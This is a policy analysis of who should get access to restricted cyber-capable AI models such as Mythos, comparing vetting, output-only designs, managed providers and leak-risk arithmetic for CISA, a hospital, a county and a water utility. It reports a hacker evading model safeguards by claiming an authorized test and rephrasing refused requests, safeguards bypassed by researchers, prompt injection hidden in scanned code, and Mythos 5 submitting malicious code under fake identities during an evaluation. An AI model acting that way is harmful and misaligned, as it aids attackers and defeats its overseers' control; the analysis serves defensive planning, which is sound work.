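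CISA got full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview around June 10, about nine weeks after the company announced the model. The agency still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Officials had discussed having CISA coordinate scans of federal networks (Washington Technology, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). An anonymous source cited by CPO Magazine said a CISA team was using Mythos to scan government software and had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities.

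The agency had a strong case for access based on its importance, but not on its maturity. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Sensitive CISA data had also just leaked. On May 15, the security firm GitGuardian was trying to alert CISA to a public online folder called "Private CISA", which held 844 megabytes of data, including administrator credentials for three AWS GovCloud servers and a list of plain-text passwords for dozens of internal systems (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)).

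A CISA contractor had been adding files to the folder regularly since November 2025. KrebsOnSecurity's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) quotes an expert who suspected that the contractor was just copying work between an office laptop and a home computer. Some passwords were a system's name followed by the current year. Biometric Update's *GitHub leak exposed CISA, DHS GovCloud keys, internal credentials* reports that the folder also exposed systems of CISA's parent department, Homeland Security.

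CISA later said it had taken "swift and comprehensive action" within moments of hearing about the leak (Asokan (2026), in *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed On Public GitHub*). KrebsOnSecurity found that the agency took more than 48 hours to cancel the GovCloud keys and many other exposed secrets. Both accounts could be true, because taking down a folder is quick but doesn't cancel the keys in it. Anyone who has already copied a key can use it until the owner cancels it. A week after the alert, the agency was still working through the exposed credentials (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)), and it received Mythos less than three weeks later.

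CISA would have done poorly on at least three of the four baseline tests. Its passwords were weak, it missed the exposed folder for about six months, and it was slow to contain the damage. It did better in 2024, when the agency itself detected the intrusion into its chemical security tool. The NSA, which had lost EternalBlue, was using Mythos two months before CISA.

One can reasonably argue for admitting both agencies anyway, since refusing them would also hurt everyone they protect. But then the baseline isn't a minimum, because an important enough applicant can get in without meeting it. A developer that admits the agencies but refuses the hospital over a shared password should acknowledge that it is judging the hospital's importance as well as its security.

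The leak also shows why the newer rules about keys matter. If the exposed keys had expired after seven days, a thief would have had at most a week to use each one, although a contractor who kept uploading files might have uploaded the replacements too. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to government security teams through AWS GovCloud, so a thief with an administrator's key to an account where the model is switched on might be able to use it, unless other controls prevented this.

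In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues that agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors should have verified access, with every action logged and faster admission during an emergency. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and so has a commercial interest in the rules. Ondrejka concedes that an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials. The article also suggests judging any program by how long an authorized defender waits for the best available tool, which is a useful measure.

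### Three applicants

The three applicants below are invented. The hospital is the one from earlier sections, with some history added.

| | County IT office | Rural hospital | Regional water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six in IT, none in security | Two in IT | Twelve in IT, two of them in security |
| Serves | 80,000 residents, including emergency dispatch | The only emergency room for an hour's drive | 400,000 customers |
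| Security posture | Unclear | Weak but improving | Good in the office, poor at the plant |
| Compliance | No violations | One reported breach | ISO 27001 certificate |
| Monitoring | Nobody reads the logs | Little | Office network only |
| Incident handling | No incidents recorded | Recovered from ransomware in nine days | No incidents recorded |
| Framework's sample tier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Likely level at Anthropic | Defense Access | Defense Access, if it replaces its login codes | Defense Access |

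**The county IT office** would miss most intrusions because it automatically deletes its logs after three days. Its spotless record makes it look like the safest of the three, but is nearly useless as evidence. Suppose any county has a 30% chance of having had an intruder in the past few years. If a county that detects 90% of intrusions reports none, the chance that it had one falls to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If this county detects only 10%, its clean record lowers the chance only to about 28% (0.27 ÷ 0.97). The developer would learn more by asking to see last week's logs, because the office would have to explain that it no longer has them all.

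Real organizations miss intrusions too. Ondrejka notes that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into outside systems during tests, and two of the affected organizations had not noticed.

The county would probably still qualify for Defense Access. It uses a second login step and can replace its keys every week, which is enough until December 15. Cost need not stop it from using OpenAI's models, since the company now offers local governments free licenses and half-price usage (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). The main risk from the missing logs is that an intruder could copy the findings from the county's network without anyone knowing.

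**The rural hospital** is the only one of the three that has shown it can handle an incident, although its record looks the worst. A ransomware gang locked its files in 2024. The hospital reported the breach to the regulator, restored everything from backups, and then added a second login step that uses codes sent by text message. If developers reject applicants for past breaches, they punish the ones that noticed and reported them, and encourage the others to keep quiet.

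Anthropic won't accept text-message codes after December 15, because a fake login page can capture them. Hardware keys for two people cost very little, so the hospital can fix this weakness in a week. Defense Access would then let it check whether a suspected flaw is real, but the penetration test it wants requires Red Team Access and an in-house team with proven skills. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead.

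The regional water utility has the strongest application. Its ISO 27001 certificate means that an outside auditor has checked how it manages information security against an international standard. But organizations choose which operations to have certified, and the utility's certificate covers only its billing office. At the treatment plant, staff and a contractor share one password for remote access to the pumps. The first page of the certificate doesn't show its limited scope, so a developer should read the statement of scope and ask separately about the plant.

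The utility is also unusual for its sector. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that more than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and that many have hardly any IT or security staff. Rules that this utility can meet may exclude nearly all the others. In August, at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian cyberattacks on water systems, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The program it describes connects Texas utilities with security companies for six months, so a small utility there can get help without applying to an AI developer.

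The utility might ask for Specialized Access because it wants to test pumps and valves. It has no team to do this, so Anthropic would probably offer it Defense Access and expect a specialist firm to apply for Specialized Access. That would be the right decision even if the plant's security were excellent, because an inexperienced tester can stop a pump by accident.

A short video call would distinguish these applicants better than their paperwork. The developer could ask each one to show when it closed the account of the last employee who left, and to log in remotely to its most important machine while the developer watches. These checks would expose problems at both the county and the utility. Anthropic couldn't do this for every Defense Access applicant in two days, but it could for the much smaller number who want to write exploits.

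## Choosing the form of access

If a developer won't let the rural hospital use a restricted model directly, a security product can still run the model in the background, a specialist can use it on the hospital's behalf, or the developer can send the hospital warnings. The table lists seven arrangements, starting with the one that would give a thief in the defender's network the most use of the model.

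| Form of access | What the defender sends | What it receives | What a thief in its network gains | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, reduced safeguards | Any request its level allows | Whatever the model produces, including exploits at higher levels | The same use of the model until somebody notices | Security specialists |
| Direct access, dual-use requests blocked | Any request, though the model refuses most security work | Code reviews, advice on settings, help with known patches | Little that the thief couldn't buy | Someone able to check the answers |
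| Narrow model built for one task | One kind of material, such as firewall settings | One kind of result | The narrow ability, plus a copy of the model if it runs on site | Someone to install it and act on results |
| Output-only access in a security product | Code, logs or data about its machines | Findings, patches or alerts | The findings, and perhaps a way to order more | Someone to review and apply the output |
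| Managed security provider | Logs, and usually remote access | Alerts, reports and sometimes repairs | The reports | One contact who can approve urgent action |
| Testing by the model's operator | Permission and a way in | A report on how an attack could succeed | The report, and possibly the tester's way in | Someone who can stop the test and fix what it finds |
| Notice of findings alone | Nothing, or a list of its products | A warning | The warning | Someone to act on it |

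Each form of access further down the table exposes less of the model to a thief. But the hospital's own systems don't become steadily safer, because a provider or tester needs access to them.

### Direct access with and without safeguards

Reduced safeguards help skilled users most. Anthropic reports that one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. Booz Allen says the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Such an analyst knows what to ask for and which answers to distrust, but the hospital's two IT staff mostly don't.

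Someone who stole the hospital's login could do whatever the login's access level allows. With Defense Access, that includes studying malicious software but not writing exploits. Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, such as mass destruction of data and damage to physical equipment.

Small organizations can also give out more access than they meant to. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a hospital whose billing clerks use the plan would reduce the safeguards for them too. Enterprise customers can limit Defense Access to chosen roles.

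Anyone can buy direct access to a model that blocks dual-use requests, such as Fable 5.2. The refusals are becoming less of a nuisance. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Someone who steals such an account gets free usage and any saved conversations, and can pose as a respectable customer.

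Preventing misuse then depends entirely on the safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's in June. But when a safeguard on a public model fails, it fails for every customer, including criminals with their own accounts, so keeping the hospital off the public model would protect nobody.

### A narrow model built for one task

A developer can also build a model with most of the dangerous abilities removed or blocked. The differential access framework suggests four methods. Distillation trains a smaller model to copy a larger one on a single task, and unlearning disrupts the parts of a model that support other tasks. These two methods might remove the dangerous abilities, but when the framework appeared in 2025, researchers had yet to show that the resulting model would be useful. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and filters screen its inputs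 and outputs. Both leave the abilities in place, so a cleverly worded request may still reach them.

Specialized models suit some tasks much better than others. A model that checks firewall settings doesn't need to know how to write an exploit, but a model that looks for flaws in code is much harder to make safe, since attackers look for the same flaws. Specialization also doesn't necessarily limit what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completes far more advanced attack requests than the general model.

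A narrow model may be small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, which would keep patient data inside the building. An intruder could then copy the whole model, but that hardly matters if the model only checks settings.

### Anthropic's output-only design

Anthropic's August design keeps Mythos 5 at full strength but does not let customers instruct it. Anthropic offers two versions, one inside other companies' security products and the other as a code scan.

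In the first version, a security company builds Mythos 5 into a product that hospitals may already use. For example, a product for repairing vulnerable machines might collect information about a hospital's computers and give Mythos a fixed task, such as suggesting patches. Staff see the suggested patches on a screen where they can't type their own requests, such as asking for an exploit. Anthropic and the security company also run checks to keep the model within its task. In September, The Datatech Times' *Tenable integrates Anthropic Claude Mythos 5 into One exposure platform* (2026) reported one such product from Tenable, whose software shows customers where they are vulnerable.

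Under the October rules, the maker of such a product must apply to Anthropic for approval, explaining what the product does, who uses it and how. Customers may not direct the model or see its raw output, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. It aims to decide on applications in about a week.

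The second version, Claude Security, scans an organization's own code. An administrator switches it on, and a user chooses a code repository. Mythos reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a category from a standard catalogue of programming mistakes, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The user can make the fix in Anthropic's coding tool, but only with models the organization could already use there, so the scan doesn't add Mythos to the coding tool. A person has to approve every patch.

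Anthropic introduced the Mythos scan for Enterprise plan customers, and the scan suits a state agency or hospital group with programmers. The rural hospital has almost no code to scan, so it would have to wait for a security company to build Mythos into a product the hospital uses.

### What a thief could still take

Anthropic's claim that output-only access is much less risky is convincing when the risk is misuse of the model. Writing an exploit usually takes several attempts. A thief with direct access to the model can test a draft, paste the error message back, and ask for corrections until the exploit works. A product that only returns patches doesn't allow that exchange.

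The code scan leaves more room for misuse because the user chooses the code. Anthropic says the scan is for code the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. If it doesn't check well, someone who stole a hospital group's login could upload a popular open-source program and get back a list of its flaws. They would still have to write the exploits, perhaps with a weaker model, but a clear description of each flaw and a suggested fix would make that much easier.

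An attacker might also hide instructions in the code or logs that Mythos reads, hoping the model will follow them. The checks on the model's behavior would have to catch such attempts too, and Anthropic's announcement includes no figures on how well those checks work.

Output-only access does not make the findings less sensitive. Anthropic reported that after a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anyone who stole that list before the flaws were fixed would not need Mythos to find them. For many unfixed flaws on its own list, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details in April, which can later prove what the company knew without revealing it (Anthropic).

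If a product finds weaknesses faster than the hospital can fix them, the list of open weaknesses grows. If it finds ten a week and the two IT staff can fix five, the list reaches 130 after six months. If the product showed only the next five to fix, someone who stole the hospital's list would get five weaknesses instead of 130, but the supplier would hold the other 125, along with those of all its other customers.

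The harm from a theft also depends on the type of output stolen. Intruders who steal an alert about a machine behaving strangely learn mostly that somebody has noticed them. If they steal a patch for a flaw that is already public, they learn which machine still needs it. The worst output to lose is a description of an unfixed flaw in commercial software.

### Service from a managed security provider

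A managed security provider can do work the hospital has no staff for, such as watching the network at night. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the provider's employees instruct the model and review its work, and the client receives only the finished result. The hospital sends logs and usually allows remote access. It still needs someone who can decide at any hour whether the provider may disconnect the billing system.

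*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) favors such providers because an improvement to one provider's tools can help all its customers. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October infrastructure program also draws on the expertise of security companies. The program's partners include CrowdStrike, Hitachi and PwC, according to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026).

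The obvious objection is the SolarWinds attack. The company made software for managing computer networks, which needs broad access to them. Customers who installed the tampered update promptly, as security guidance recommends, let the hackers in. Roughly 18,000 organizations received the update, and the hackers concentrated on those that interested them most. In February 2021 the White House put the number of these at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The victims included FireEye, despite its security expertise.

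Security products are attractive targets for the same reason. Ee and Kraprayoon note that these products often sit at the boundary between networks and have wide access to what lies behind it. They cite Mandiant's finding that the four flaws exploited most often in 2024 were all in network edge devices. A supplier can also do widespread damage by accident, as CrowdStrike did in 2024 when its faulty update disrupted airports around the world.

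Whether one provider is riskier than many separate hospitals depends on how much more harm is done when everyone's findings leak at once. Suppose 200 hospitals manage the tools themselves, and each has a 5% chance of leaking its findings in a given year. On average, ten will leak each year. If one provider with a 1% chance of a leak holds the findings of all 200, the average falls to two, but in most years none leak and occasionally all 200 leak together. When attackers hit ten hospitals at different times, neighboring hospitals can take their patients, which may be impossible if attackers hit all 200 in the same week. If a simultaneous leak does more than five times as much harm per hospital as separate leaks, the provider is the worse choice. These probabilities are invented, but a provider should clearly have to be much more secure than its clients.

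The objection is weaker for a hospital that already has a provider. That provider can get into the hospital's network with or without Mythos. Mythos mainly adds a much longer list of every client's weaknesses, and perhaps software that can act on clients' machines. The provider can limit the damage by encrypting each client's findings under a separate key and by sending any update to a few clients first.

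Anthropic's published requirements don't become stricter as a provider gains clients. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it attests to the usual security controls and has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent work. To serve clients, it must also explain how the service runs and name a security contact and a responsible officer. These requirements seem light for a company that might hold details of security weaknesses at 200 hospitals.

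Relying on a single model is another form of concentration. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries. A provider can prepare for such a shutdown by testing its service with a second developer's model, but the hospital has no time to do so.

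### Testing by the model's operator

For the most dangerous models, the differential access framework proposes limiting direct access to a very small group. The developer or a government would use the model to help other organizations. It might warn them about flaws the model has found or, with their permission, attack their systems as a hostile state would. The framework calls this "high-capability adversarial testing as a service".

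A test of the regional water utility might begin with an agreement on which systems the model may attack and who can stop it. The model's operator then lets it look for a route from the office network to the pumps, and afterward tells the utility what worked and what to change. The operator may report only the lessons and leave out the attack techniques, so that anyone who steals the report can't repeat the attack. That also makes the report less useful, because the utility may need another test to confirm that its repair works.

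Few people can imitate a sophisticated attacker by hand, and doing so can take them weeks or months. An automated service could test many more organizations. But a developer has little reason to build one unless it can recover the money from customers, and the price might then exclude the organizations that need the tests most. The framework proposes the service for keystone defenders, so extending it to the water utility or the hospital would probably take public money.

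The operator may also need access to sensitive systems, such as those that store patient records or control a treatment plant. If an intelligence agency runs the tests, clients may worry that it will keep the flaws secret for its own use, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue. They may also fear that regulators will hold the results against them. A private operator avoids some of those suspicions but would still accumulate information about its clients' security flaws.

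The model can also do more than anyone intended. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub.

A safer method is to test a digital twin, a working copy of the system in software. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that US national laboratories provide such copies of industrial controls for testing defensive tools. They also cite UPGRADE, a program in which the US health research agency ARPA-H is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building digital twins of whole hospitals. Testers could run penetration tests on these copies without risk to patients, but a copy may lack the forgotten server or shared password that a real intruder would use.

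### Notice of findings alone

The operator can also examine widely used products itself and send the results to whoever needs them. A software maker needs enough detail to write a patch, while the hospital only needs to know that its appointment server is at risk and it should take the server off the internet until a fix arrives.

Even a vague warning can help attackers find the flaw. If thousands of hospitals are told to switch off one feature, attackers will learn of it and can use their own models to search that feature for the flaw. The operator should therefore usually warn the maker first and everyone else when the patch is ready, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

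Open-source projects can already get something close to this through a free service Anthropic launched in October, which regularly scans the code of projects that sign up. The hospital would benefit, and would have nothing to do until the fix arrived as an update. But warnings help only if someone acts on them, as the NHS found with WannaCry.

### Defenders these arrangements miss

Many small utilities have no managed security provider and use no product that a supplier could build Mythos into. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the market won't solve this quickly, because security companies have little incentive to build products for a small and fragmented group of customers. They propose that governments fund engineers to work inside these organizations. Anthropic's infrastructure program includes on-site engineers, but a company can't send one to every small water system.

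Governments could also provide the service themselves. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, recommends AI-based services similar to CISA's existing CyberHygiene and CyberSentry programs. Such services would suit a town that can't choose or manage a supplier. But CISA might struggle to take on thousands of new clients with its reduced workforce.

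Old and isolated control systems are a separate difficulty. Some treatment plants keep their controls off the internet, so a hosted model can't monitor them. Connecting the controls to a model would create the route for intruders that isolation was meant to prevent. A plant could instead install a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction. The model could then read the plant's data and raise an alarm, but neither the model nor an intruder could use that link to send a command back. Otherwise, an engineer can visit and check the settings, or the plant can run a narrow model on site. None of these measures would enable a thirty-year-old controller to check a password, and Constantin's article includes a warning that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

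Price can exclude defenders who meet the security requirements. In April, Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, after participants' free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Suppose, hypothetically, that a penetration test used 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. It would cost $7,500. One such test for each of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding supervision and repairs, though a village with a single pump would need much less. A shared service that examines a common controller once and sends the results to everyone who uses it would be far cheaper than testing each utility separately.

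The best form of access depends on the job as well as the defender's security, and one organization may need several forms. The rural hospital could use a public model for its settings, a provider for monitoring, and an outside firm for the penetration test it first asked about.

| Defender's security | Task | Suitable form of access | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with its own testers | Break into its own systems and prove that flaws are real | Direct access with reduced safeguards | Limits on who can use the account |
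| Well-protected accounts and some security skill, but no testers | Check suspected flaws and investigate incidents | Direct access at a lower level, such as Defense Access | A safe place for the findings |
| Weak | Review settings, sort alerts and apply known patches | Direct access with dual-use requests blocked | Someone to check the answers |
| Weak to moderate, with its own programmers | Find and fix flaws in its own code | Output-only code scan | Encrypted findings and time to fix them |
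| Weak, with nobody on duty at night | Detect and stop intrusions | Managed security provider, or output-only alerts if someone can respond | A contact who can approve a shutdown |
| Isolated or very old control systems | List machines and check their settings | Narrow model on site, or a visiting engineer | Replacement or separation of equipment that can't be secured |
| Highly critical but too weak for direct access | Learn whether a skilled attacker could get in | Testing by the operator or a specialist firm, on a copy where possible | Agreed limits and money for repairs |
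| Weak, with only commercial software | Learn what to patch or disconnect | Notice of findings | An up-to-date inventory and time to act |

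## Deciding who goes first

Once a developer knows which form of access suits each applicant, it has to choose whom to admit and in what order. It can start by comparing the harm that early access would prevent with the harm a leak would cause. This comparison uses invented numbers, so it can't determine who should get access, but it shows which facts matter most.

### When early access pays

If N recipients each have an independent chance p of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the earlier example, 50 well-secured recipients at 1% each had a 39% chance of at least one leak. At 10% each, the chance is over 99%, so a developer that gives direct access to 50 weakly secured organizations should expect a leak. Adding a single 10% recipient to the well-secured group raises that group's chance by about 6 percentage points.

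Let that recipient be the regional water utility. Early access pays if

a × r × D > ΔP × M

On the left, a is the chance of a serious attack on the utility during the year, D is the damage it would do, and r is the share of that damage the model would prevent. On the right, ΔP is the added chance of a leak, and M is the harm a leak would do beyond what attackers can already cause.

If a is 10%, r is 20% and D is $20 million, early access saves an average of $400,000 a year. If a leak would do $100 million of extra harm, the added 6 percentage points of leak risk cost an average of $6 million, so the utility fails the test. Output-only access that keeps the harm of a leak down to $1 million would reduce that cost to $60,000, and the utility would pass. The savings equal the added cost when a leak would do about $6.7 million of extra harm.

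| Case | Yearly gain | Added chance of a leak | Leak harm at which the two sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility, as above | $400,000 | 6 points | $6.7 million |
| Attacks on it become twice as likely | $800,000 | 6 points | $13 million |
| Its staff can use only a quarter of what the model finds | $100,000 | 6 points | $1.7 million |
| Its own leak chance falls from 10% to 2% | $400,000 | 1.2 points | $33 million |
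| Rural hospital, using the model for monitoring, with a 5% leak chance | $50,000 | 3 points | $1.7 million |
| Software supplier with a 1% leak chance, whose flaws could do $5 billion of damage | $100 million | 0.6 points | $17 billion |

Cutting the utility's leak chance to 2% changes the result more than doubling the danger it faces does. This helps because a developer can require hardware keys but can't control how often attackers try. The supplier passes at almost any plausible figure, since its break-even point exceeds the $10 billion in damage that Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, attributes to WannaCry and NotPetya together.

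The test counts only the first leak, so each new recipient seems to add less risk than the one before, which matters for large programs. If a developer admits 100 water utilities at once, the utilities together gain $40 million a year, while the chance of a leak rises by about 60 percentage points, from 39% to almost 100%. The break-even harm is then $66 million, ten times the figure for a single utility.

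Counting only the first leak is reasonable if that leak does all the damage, as when somebody posts an exploit online for everyone. If each leak gives the capability to a different gang, the developer should count all the leaks it expects. With 100 utilities, that is ten a year, and the break-even harm falls to $4 million. Usually only one thief or group uses a stolen login before the developer cancels it, so counting all expected leaks seems better for hosted models.

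### Leaks that happen together

Recipients often depend on the same suppliers, so their leaks aren't really independent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June breach at Klue, a business intelligence platform. Hackers got in with an old credential and stole the tokens that connected Klue's customers to other services. They then took data from the Salesforce accounts of at least five security firms, which a developer would expect to be careful.

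Ee and Kraprayoon give an example closer to AI. Attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent frameworks rely on, and the code collected credentials from anyone who installed the package. A developer's most enthusiastic customers, who connect the model to their own tools, are probably the most likely to have such a package installed.

Suppose half of each recipient's 1% leak chance comes from one supplier they all use. The chance of at least one leak among 50 recipients falls from 39% to about 23%, but the average number of leaks stays the same because a failure at the supplier leaks all 50 logins at once. Assessing applicants one at a time won't reveal this risk, so the developer has to ask all of them which products store their keys and compare the answers.

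There isn't enough public evidence to replace the invented leak probabilities with real ones. In the healthcare survey, 92% of organizations reported a cyberattack, but most of those attacks wouldn't have exposed a login. Verizon counts breaches but not the organizations that had none, so its figures don't show what share of organizations are breached.

If no Glasswing member has leaked, which nobody outside Glasswing can be sure of, that record would rule out the highest leak rates for its own members. About 200 organizations with access for half a year amount to at most 100 recipient-years. If the true leak rate were 10% a year, the chance of seeing no leaks would be less than 1 in 30,000 (0.9^100). But a rate of 3% would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time, and a rate of 1% would do so 37% of the time.

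### Software suppliers first

Many applicants may pass the test, but vetting time, engineers and free credits are limited. In April, Anthropic dealt with this by starting with companies whose code many other organizations run. It argued that these partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can target. One patch from Microsoft can protect the hospital, the county and the utility, and the AI developer has to vet only Microsoft.

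Going first also gives the supplier time to fix its backlog of flaws before customers start reporting them. If 500 hospitals scanned the same appointment software before its maker did, the maker might receive 500 reports of each flaw and have to work out which were duplicates.

This approach helps a hospital only if someone there installs the patches. In October, six months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. That is a reason not to assume that helping suppliers is enough, though it doesn't show that another order would have worked better. If hospitals had received access first, they would have run into the same shortage of people to fix things, probably sooner.

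### Where a failure does most harm

Ee and Kraprayoon compare a head start to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time to vaccinate the most vulnerable. They suggest two ways to choose whom to help first. One is by reach, which favors cloud companies and managed security providers because they already serve many customers. The other is by consequence, which favors operators of energy, water, transport and communications, along with parts of the defense industry.

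The proposed list of defenders who would get access first is much narrower than the official definition of critical infrastructure, which includes shopping malls. It would start from CISA's list of National Critical Functions, such as supplying water and transmitting electricity. The choice would also take into account how long each service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

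Recovery time can reverse a ranking based on the number of people affected. Suppose one attack cuts power to 400,000 people for four hours, and another cuts off water to 80,000 people for five days. The power cut amounts to 1.6 million person-hours without service and the water cut to 9.6 million, so the smaller utility should come first by this measure. The rural hospital also looks more important, because patients have nowhere else to go while it is down.

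An obvious objection to giving the most consequential operators access first is that they are often the least able to use a model. Ee and Kraprayoon largely agree. They write that a hospital or utility needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into daily operations, and that building this capacity takes time. Their argument therefore supports giving the water utility help first, such as the government-funded engineers they propose, but not necessarily early access to a model.

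Ranking organizations by consequence can also produce a different order than ranking them by reach. A security provider with 200 hospital clients has more reach than any one hospital, but its clients may include none of the hospitals that matter most to their regions. A developer could choose suppliers by reach and decide where to send its engineers by consequence, since the two decisions draw on different resources.

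### Broad access with graduated safeguards

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argued for admitting many more defenders. It said that attackers won't wait, that criminals can do real harm with mid-range models, and that advanced abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. OpenAI therefore expected that limiting access to a small circle of approved partners would leave most defenders behind without holding attackers back for long. It proposed "controlled acceleration" instead, with stricter vetting and monitoring as the model becomes more powerful or more permissive.

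The plan still gives priority to companies that can protect thousands or millions of others, and among the key sectors it starts with finance. OpenAI said that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run such models themselves, and that it would reach them through security companies, sector organizations and programs supported by CISA. The rural hospital would therefore not get direct access early, even under the plan that favors broad access.

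Graduated access depends on safeguards that can tell defenders from attackers, and these have a poor record. Uren recounts a report by OALABS Research on a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two public models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hacker was not sophisticated, and even edited his résumé on a computer he had hacked. He told the models that he was doing an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rephrasing the request.

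On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it didn't have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level models and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Fable 5 came out a week later with safeguards that Amazon's researchers got around. Newer safeguards may be better, but a developer shouldn't rely on them alone when deciding how widely to offer exploit writing.

OpenAI can answer that a developer learns more from verifying a hospital's identity, login controls and list of systems than from reading its prompts. That is fair, but someone has to check all of those things, which makes broad access narrower again.

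### The case against gating

Some critics, including Jaya Baloo, security chief at the company Aisle, doubt that developers should restrict these models at all. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Baloo concedes that restrictions can reduce the number of people able to carry out sophisticated attacks, because a capable model gives beginners expertise that takes years to acquire. But she argues that defenders need the same expertise to decide which flaw to fix first.

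Baloo also thinks restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers because defenders must work within budgets and purchasing rules. She cites the 1990s export controls on encryption software, which she says mainly delayed defenders.

The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. Strong encryption lets a criminal hide messages, but it doesn't help them find a way into a hospital's network, as an exploit-writing model can. Baloo's own test is whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. This is the comparison above applied to everyone at once, and the answer can go either way depending on the model.

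Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The hacker's 14 victims are some evidence for his view, since restricting Mythos did not protect them. But delaying bad actors can be valuable even if the restriction eventually fails. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that in July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, then the newest large Chinese model, an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. Criminals who relied on downloadable models had clearly weaker tools that summer.

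The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a position between the two, concluding that controlled access may give defenders time but is unlikely to last because the technology spreads so quickly. If so, the value of controlled access depends on how much time defenders gain and how they use it.

### How long the head start lasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match the model. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned that estimate. In June, Anthropic shortened it to 6 to 12 months. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, as SC Media reported.

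OpenAI kept its model's most advanced security features for vetted users, so ordinary criminals gained less than the score suggests. Vetted users keep their head start over these criminals until the criminals can get a comparable model without working safeguards. That will most likely be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. AISI based this estimate on two tests. In the first, it gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The second test was a simulated corporate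 network where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released in November 2025.

Mythos looked like it might be harder for open-weight models to match. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber ability. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027.

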